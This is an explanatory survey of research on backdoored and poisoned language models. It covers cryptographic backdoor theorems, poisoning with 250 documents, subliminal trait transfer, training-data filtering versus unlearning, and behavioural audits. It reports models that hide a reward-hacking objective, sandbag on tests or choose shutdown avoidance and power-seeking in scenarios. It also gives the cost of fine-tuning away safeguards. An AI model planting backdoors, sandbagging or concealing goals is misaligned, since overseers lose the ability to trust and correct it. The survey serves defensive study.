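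Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. Ignoring the omitted factors, the distance is √(100/10,000), or 0.1, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models could detect at most 15% of backdoored ones. The term 2^(*n*/*m*) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing it by √(*nm*), which is 1,000, still leaves about 10²⁷, so the backdoor is very strong unless the later layers distort differences by an extraordinary amount. More compression in the first layer makes the backdoor both harder to detect and stronger.

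This is possible because honest networks of this kind already contain lists of numbers that work like *z*. Nobody can find them in a realistic time if the same kind of cryptographic assumption that underlies the new post-quantum standards holds. The dishonest trainer picks *z* first and then draws a first layer that suits it, and the resulting matrix is statistically almost the same as an honest one. The main difference between the two models is what the trainer knows, so examining the weights can't reliably reveal the backdoor. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find a list like *z*, but could also find one in an honest model.

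The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, because training normally changes their first layer, and their other layers needn't meet the second condition. Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that extended undetectable backdoors to some language models, but that work relies on a cryptographic tool far too slow for practical use. The theorem's backdoor also makes different inputs look alike, whereas a sleeper agent's switches on a new behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that Microsoft's scanner must fail, but it does rule out a general-purpose inspection that could certify any neural network as free of backdoors.

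A defender might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, so that the attacker's small alteration no longer has its intended effect. This works if the defender knows roughly how large the alterations are. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it, and enough noise to stop every attack may make the model useless.

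### Why poisoned data may give a backdoor away

The theorems assume an attacker who controls the random numbers or the weights. Many attackers can only add bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that favours the defender against these attackers.

A backdoored model has to distinguish inputs that contain the trigger from inputs that don't. If the attacker installs the backdoor through labelled examples, the training process has to learn this rule from those examples, so the rule can't be too hard to learn. A defender with equally many labelled examples could in principle run the same process and learn the same rule. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the key would also have to reach the model through the labels.

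Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. The success of the attack and the reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was built on a hard cryptographic problem.

A site that has just received an unknown model may be unable to use this method, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Testers might find some by chance, or they might come from an investigation after an attack. Kaneko states that the proof covers only reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The method would be most useful after an incident, when an investigator has seen some triggers and wants to block every other input that would have the same effect.

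Khilar presents the weight-reading method as practical support for Kaneko's argument. The method goes further than that argument by needing no examples of the trigger, so Kaneko's proof doesn't guarantee that it will work. An attacker can defeat a particular detector even if a defender with the right examples could still reconstruct the rule.

### Would public randomness close the gap?

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoored training differs from honest training only in how the trainer draws the random numbers for the first layer. Because the training data and every later update follow the honest procedure, the backdoored model would pass a proof of training unless the proof also covered where those random numbers came from.

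Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies for this problem in their own backdoors. The person checking the model could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one is honest. The researchers also proved that their backdoors for simple networks stay undetectable even if the trainer publishes its random numbers afterwards.

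Applying these remedies to the 2026 theorem requires a fairly direct inference. The trainer has to choose *z* before drawing the first layer. If a fixed public formula instead produced that layer from a random number that nobody could predict or control, the trainer would have to find a suitable *z* afterwards, which the theorem assumes is infeasible. Publicly verifiable randomness should therefore block this particular backdoor.

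The check would also take little computation, because training never changes the first layer. Anyone with the finished weights could recompute that layer from the public number and see whether it matches, without a proof of the whole training run. The trainer would have to commit to the formula and the network's design before the number became public. Otherwise, the trainer could try many combinations and keep a convenient one.

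Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could use *z* to prove that it trained a model, since nobody else could produce such a list of numbers. A developer who had to use public randomness could no longer do this.

Training changes an ordinary language model's starting weights, so checking them would also require a record or proof of the later steps. Goldwasser and colleagues add that verified training suits a company that only runs an agreed procedure on its computers. It is much harder to apply when the company also contributes its expertise, for example by choosing the data. Public randomness also does not protect against poisoned data, because a model can learn a backdoor from poisoned examples even when the random numbers used in training have not been tampered with.

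## Is it safer to trace training data or to inspect it?

Tracing is safer when nothing in the data looks wrong, as when a model passes on a hidden trait to another model through lists of numbers. Inspection is safer when records of the data's origin are missing or false, or when someone has tampered with a trusted source. Most developers need both, because a few hundred bad documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and most large collections lack records detailed enough to trace those documents.

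### What a lineage record contains

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the history of 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. For each one they recorded the original source of the text, the organisations that created the dataset, the licences, and the larger collection that had absorbed it. Their main concern was legal use. A record that also serves safety would need details such as these:

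| Entry | What it lets a developer do later |
|---|---|
| The web page or other source of each item | Remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad |
| The collection date and a hash of the content | Notice that a page has changed since someone selected it |
| Each filtering and editing step | Find the step that let a bad item through |
| The exact model that wrote any synthetic data | Test that model for unwanted traits |

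Collections drawn from the web rarely have all this, because they are huge and developers often repackage datasets that others have already combined. Mahari and colleagues add that developers have less reason to name their sources now that copyright owners are watching more closely.

More than 70% of the licences checked on GitHub and Hugging Face in the first audit were unspecified. The auditors' own research cut that share to about 30%, which means much of the missing information still existed elsewhere. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence didn't match the restrictions set by its sources. Someone who loses track of a dataset's licence has probably lost other parts of its history too, though a wrong licence doesn't itself mean the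 data contains a backdoor.

Outsiders usually see even less. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 that published weights but little else, 23 gave the size of the training data, five adequately explained how the developer acquired it, and none gave a full breakdown by subject. Later releases often disclosed less than earlier ones, with disclosure scores falling in 11 of 24 comparisons and rising in six. The developers may keep better records internally. A few projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, publish their data, but *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that outsiders still can't confirm the exact training process unless they can reproduce it.

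### What governments ask for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance on securing AI data. The first of its ten recommendations, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025), is to use authoritative sources where possible and keep a cryptographically signed database of where data came from. As with photos and model files, a signed entry can still be false.

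The guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for that summary, which includes the types of data and their overall size, among other things. The summary can help regulators and copyright owners decide what to investigate, but it doesn't list individual documents, so it won't reveal a few hundred poisoned ones.

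### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, received half or twice as much. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data.

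The backdoor was a harmless one that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

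The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, more than 20 times their share for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents, but the attack needed only 250, which one person could write. A larger training set also gives an attacker more places to plant them.

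The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

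In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish test, the largest model in a single training run produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts containing a rare trigger. With about 500,000 documents, the average was 10.5%, and a trigger made of ordinary text worked on 92.7% of prompts. Backdoors can therefore survive clean later training, but 250 documents won't be enough for every behaviour.

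Nobody knows how these results extend to frontier models. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a planted preference for one company over another faded more in larger models. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. The percentage of bad data still matters for some kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that a model's general quality falls as the poisoned share rises.

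### What a filter has to catch

Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. Almost all the flagged documents would be clean, but this is less of a problem than it is for a newsroom, because the developer can discard everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the collection. That loss may be uneven, though. Islam and Zaman cite an audit in which filtering disproportionately removed text associated with minorities.

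The documents that the filter misses matter more. If it catches a share *r* of poisoned documents and the attacker needs *n* to get through, the attacker has to plant about

*n* / (1 − *r*)

With *n* at 250, a filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Filtering makes an attack harder, but an attacker who can post automatically may still manage it. The formula also assumes that the attacker can't tell what the filter detects. Random gibberish is probably easy to recognise. Hu and colleagues got better results with documents written as ordinary prose, which contain few signs for a filter to detect.

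Graf and colleagues tested standard filters by simulating planted comments on web pages. About 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. The filters discarded most pages in both groups, but for reasons that had little to do with the planted comments. They screen for low-quality text, and a false comment can be well written.

Lineage helps once somebody finds one poisoned document, because a developer who knows where every item came from can check or remove everything else from the same source.

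### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They later published the work in *Nature*. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher writes sequences of random numbers.
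3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers.

The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*). Cloud and colleagues also transmitted broadly harmful behaviour this way, even after removing numbers with negative associations.

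A content filter misses this because it checks the meaning of the data, and the numbers contain no reference to owls. The likely explanation is that the teacher's instruction slightly changes how often it picks certain numbers. A student with the same starting weights learns to match those choices, and the easiest weight changes for doing so also move it towards a preference for owls. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers may have no connection to owls.

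van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The effect on students varied widely. One named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a control model, while another model family showed almost no effect.

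Gisler and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary language. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that wasn't faithful. The student model's preference for dolphins still rose by about 18 percentage points.

A shared starting model seems to matter most when the training data is numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that numbers from an OLMo teacher did not pass on a liking for cats, dogs or tigers to a Qwen student. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which natural-language text carried a trait between models of different designs. Using a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk but may not remove it.

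Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on traits. In their experiments, the effect appeared with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a few added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. These results are good reasons to expect less transmission in many real systems, but plenty of developers use LoRA and keep the same prompt. *Beyond Owls* (2026) also describes the effect as sensitive to the set-up, but reports transferring a backdoor and a tendency to hack.

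A record of which model generated the data would reveal the risk even when the data look harmless. The developer could see that teacher and student share a starting model, then examine the teacher directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. But the record has to be precise. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, the most common generator of synthetic datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", so a developer wouldn't know which model to examine. Tests of the student should also be broad, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

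Inspection may improve too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that, in its tests, identified and prevented this kind of transfer without harming the student model's performance.

### When an accurate record gives false comfort

LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, lists links instead of storing the images. If a website's address expires, anyone can buy it and put different images behind the old links. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 images, for around $60. Every link in the record would still be correct. Checking the images against hashes taken when the collection was made would expose the switch, but would also reject images that a site had only resized.

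Reputable sources can also contain text written by outsiders. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled, and a record that lists only the website wouldn't distinguish a stranger's comment from the article above it. An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset with a false account of its origins. In all these cases, somebody has to inspect the content. A sensible compromise is to use the record to decide what to inspect most closely, starting with pages that anyone can edit.

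### Testing whether a model trained on particular data

If a developer won't say which data it used, an outsider can test the finished model. *Membership inference* asks whether one particular document was in the training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the document, using the average loss

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | earlier tokens)

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives to each actual token *xₜ*. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before. But a model also predicts clichés and standard legal wording well without having seen that exact document, and large models may read each training document only once, which leaves a faint trace.

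In 2024, Duan and colleagues found that tests for whether a text was in a model's training data barely beat guessing in most settings on language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Some earlier tests had looked much better because they compared older training documents with newer ones the model hadn't seen. A test can do well on that comparison by detecting when a text was written.

*Dataset inference* combines weak signals from many documents. A publisher might compare the model's loss on 1,000 published articles with its loss on 1,000 similar unpublished ones. If the model predicts the published articles clearly better, it may have trained on them. Maini and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version separated training data from unseen data across parts of a large public collection with no false positives. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional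 Fingerprints* (2026) offers data owners a way to test whether a model was fine-tuned on their data, and warns that the same techniques could expose private information.

The dispute is over whether anyone can know the false positive rate in a real case. Zhang, Das and colleagues argued in 2024 that measuring it would require a similar model trained without the disputed data, which an outsider normally can't produce. The publisher's unpublished articles are an imperfect substitute because they may be rougher drafts or cover different subjects. The model could then predict the published articles better even if it never trained on them.

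Data owners can get a more reliable test by preparing before they publish. Suppose an owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, hides it in the published data and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that wasn't trained on the data would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning the published string the highest probability. The owner may need to repeat the string many times for a model to learn it, and a developer who removes duplicates could delete it. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the developer left the data out.

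## Is it better to leave knowledge out of a model than to remove it later?

Leaving detailed technical knowledge out of a model is usually better than removing it later. In models whose weights anyone can download, filtering a subject out of the training data has so far been harder to undo than removing it after training. The protection is still modest, because in published tests someone who already had suitable data could have restored the knowledge for less than $100 of computing. For dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive, adding good examples to the training data has worked better than removing bad ones.

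The choice matters most for open-weight models. As with watermarks, anyone who downloads such a model can skip a safeguard that runs as a separate step, so the protection has to be in the weights and withstand further training.

### The two procedures and the test

Filtering happens before *pretraining*, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The developer searches the collection for documents about the unwanted subject, removes them and trains the model on the rest.

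Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. The developer trains it a little further using two sets of text, one on the unwanted subject and one that the model should still handle well. One common method, RMU, changes the model until text on the unwanted subject produces internal activity close to a random pattern, while other text produces the same activity as before. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activity produced by unwanted text away from its original pattern. Both methods take far less computation than training a new model.

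To compare the two approaches, researchers fine-tune each model on the missing subject, as an attacker would, and count how many training steps or tokens it needs to perform as well as an unprotected model. This measures *tamper resistance*, or how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard. Unlearning has done badly on these tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), attackers have often undone it within dozens of steps, and even the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps in independent tests.

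### Deep Ignorance

In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported a much more durable result. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter had three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology.
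2. A program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents passed at this point.
3. A classifier read the documents that contained at least two of the terms and decided which to remove.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. But the results come mostly from a blunt keyword search, because the researchers didn't use the classifier on most of the data. For the first 500 billion tokens, they removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the total. Only one of their two main filtered models used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion tokens.

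O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they also used a stricter version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not clearly decline.

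The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models kept their protection. This matters in practice because many people fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

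The usual explanation is that unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, where a little training can restore it, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges this explanation for the Deep Ignorance models and shows that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

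Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. An attacker who can find the right document might not gain much from the model, though it could still help a novice understand the document.

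### What 10,000 steps are worth

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps would cost only about $50. This assumes that the attacker already has the right data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a small obstacle to an attacker, but they hope that getting the data will be a larger one. The question set and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much the need for such data would slow a real attacker.

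For some models, the data needed to restore missing knowledge are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, and left out the proteins of viruses. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the effect grew with model size. But the missing sequences are mostly public, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with size, so it might become a barrier for much larger models. The tests measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, not whether they could help anyone cause harm.

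### Filtering words and training against a subject

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence concerns the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

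A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the method, the model could read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering and document filtering both became more effective as the models grew.

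Filtering's advantage over unlearning varied just as much. To restore the largest model's performance on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore not hold for every subject, filter or unlearning method.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the discarded documents to use. They also chose medicine as the stand-in, and first removed the documents that a classifier ranked as most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. During pretraining on the rest, they interrupted the normal process every 50 steps to train the model *against* the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

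ordinary step: *θ* → *θ* − *η*∇*L*(kept text)

suppression step: *θ* → *θ* + *cη*∇*L*(medical text)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *L* is its prediction error, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error rises fastest, *η* sets the step size and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The first step makes the model better at predicting ordinary text, and the second makes it worse at predicting medical text. The extra steps increase the amount of computation by about 2%.

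The table shows how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's performance on such papers.

| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

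In the larger model, suppression during pretraining required 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. General performance barely changed, although the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than it did with filtering alone.

Glarou and Jaggi applied the unlearning method RMU to a model they had already filtered, so their study doesn't compare filtering with unlearning alone. It suggests that unlearning adds little to a filter, while suppression steps during pretraining, a similar kind of training, add much more. These steps use gradient ascent, which tends to damage a model's general abilities when developers use it for unlearning after pretraining. Spreading the steps through pretraining probably allows the rest of the training to repair the damage.

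In absolute terms, all these safeguards were weak. Even the 2.09 million tokens in the last row are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. The researchers also pretrained each model only once. Nobody has yet shown that the gain carries over to dangerous subjects or to much larger models.

### A filter is a detector at an earlier stage

Leaving knowledge out of a model is a way to build trust at creation, but it relies on detection. A filter has to find the unwanted documents among hundreds of millions of others, and it misses some and wrongly flags harmless ones, just as a detector that examines finished pictures does.

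In the last 50 billion tokens of the Deep Ignorance data, the keyword search flagged 9.4% of the documents, but the classifier confirmed only 5.0% of all documents as harmful. Nearly half of the flagged documents were therefore false alarms, if the classifier was right. Losing them mainly affects biology and related subjects.

The right threshold depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. When Glarou and Jaggi chose documents to train against, they set a strict threshold. In a test, 94% of the documents selected at that threshold were medical, but they made up only 51% of all the medical documents. The strict threshold suited this purpose because training against a document selected by mistake would have made the model worse at something useful. For removal, they used a much looser threshold because every medical document that is missed teaches the model some medicine.

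Models can learn from even short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. When they deliberately made their classifier less accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier, particularly in larger models, but it also reduces general performance somewhat. A filter that searches for one subject will also miss most poisoned documents, which can be about anything.

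A developer can't easily undo what a model has learned from a document, whereas an editor who doubts a detector's verdict can examine the picture again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that a filter's failure may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and that the developer may then have to retrain the model from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) needed about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip to train each of their models, which were the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is about $80,000 for a model far smaller than today's best. The developer could instead use unlearning on the finished model, but this protects less well.

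Readers can learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless it gives details. OpenAI's attempt to filter data for its open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that developers often don't publish how much data they removed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal data among the data filtered out for one recent model, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Such filtering is sensible, but it's quite different from trying to keep out a whole area of dangerous biology.

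### Does the advantage extend to dispositions?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that careful choice of pretraining data can build in strong safeguards against harmful tendencies as well as capabilities. The evidence is more mixed for tendencies than for capabilities, and it favours a different method.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained by another team on data without toxic or harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering affects a model's knowledge and its dispositions differently. A precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows. But a model doesn't need specialized facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request, and it may need to know what harm looks like to refuse.

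Rathi and Radford's results complicate this a little. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused medical and other questions at similar rates. The researchers suggest that the token-removal model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That is easier than judging whether a sentence made of ordinary words is harmful, so the result may not apply to toxic text.

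An alternative is to rewrite harmful material instead of deleting it. In 2025, Maini and colleagues introduced methods called *safety pretraining*. They added explanations of why the content was harmful, turned the worst examples into requests followed by refusals, and marked harmful passages with a special token. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists this among several recent efforts to shape a model's behaviour from the start of training.

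In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce the rewritten material. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding the material to safe text from the start, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or never. Before any further training, the model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt. With ordinary text generation, the models that received the material from 20% or 60% were safest. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the models that received it from the start or from 20% did better.

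The best time to start also depended on how the model would generate text. Some models had learned the special tag, so the software could discard any draft that the model was likely to tag as harmful. Starting at the beginning worked best for this method. A developer therefore has to decide how it will use the model before choosing the best training schedule, though a result from such small models gives only rough guidance.

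### Teaching a model what a good AI does

Tice and colleagues studied how descriptions of AI in training data influence a model's behaviour. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to write as an AI assistant might imitate those systems. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

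They then gave the models short scenarios with a choice of two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. They had based the artificial documents on some of these scenarios and held out the rest to test whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios used for the documents | Other scenarios |
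|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the bad examples helped, but adding good ones helped much more. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about AI systems in such situations, so it had little to guide its choice. Adding documents is also simpler, because nobody has to find every bad example.

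The difference persisted after the researchers trained all the models to be helpful assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Average scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. The researchers have only a tentative explanation for this.

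Timing mattered less for disposition than it does for knowledge. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in an extra stage, the last 1% of the base model's training, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they added examples throughout. A developer who finds a problem with a model's disposition late could therefore train the existing model on better examples without repeating the whole run, which makes the problem easier to correct than a failed knowledge filter.

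A two-option question is a weak test of character, and the models were too small to act on their own over long tasks. Finding out whether a disposition took hold therefore requires broader testing of the finished model. Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples gave no protection against *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely. Someone who downloads an open-weight model could still spoil its behaviour this way, on purpose or by accident.

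## How much can a behavioural audit of a finished model find?

A behavioural audit can find many unwanted tendencies in a finished model, but its success depends heavily on how the model acquired them. A clean result is weak evidence that the model has none. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted a hidden behaviour in each of 56 models. Their automated investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and 58.0% using the best additional tool.

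Behaviour is the hardest thing to assure at creation. A developer can sign the weights, prove some of the training steps and publish its methods, but no known certificate shows that the finished model has the values the developer intended. Signatures and proofs each cover one exact file or calculation, while honesty is a pattern in what a model does across a huge range of situations, most of which nobody has anticipated. Training a model on text about well-behaved AI makes bad choices rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so somebody still has to test the finished model.

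### A written target

A developer can at least state its aims in advance. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training Claude and that describes how the model should behave. One desired behaviour, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), is "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed". An auditor can test this by giving the model the same task twice, once with a notice that it is a test, and comparing the results.

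Anthropic's audits measure how well its models follow the constitution. Anthropic reports in the system card released with Claude Sonnet 5 that the model follows it better than Sonnet 4.6 did.

A written target, such as a constitution, also helps an auditor interpret what they find. One of the behaviours in AuditBench is a strong concern for animals, which leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals. Without knowing what the developer wanted, an auditor can't tell whether this is a fault or a design choice. But a company could publish an admirable constitution and still produce a model that doesn't follow it.

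### The auditing game

To find out whether audits work, researchers need a model with a known fault and auditors who don't know what it is. In a 2025 test of this kind, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

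That result was encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Auditors did worse in another game, run by Taylor and colleagues. Those who could only give the models inputs and read their outputs failed to identify models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start each run with no memory of the last. But researchers still had only a handful of models with planted faults to test these agents on, too few to show which auditing methods work in general.

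### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances, as with a subtle preference for Russia's interests that shows up in discussions of policy.

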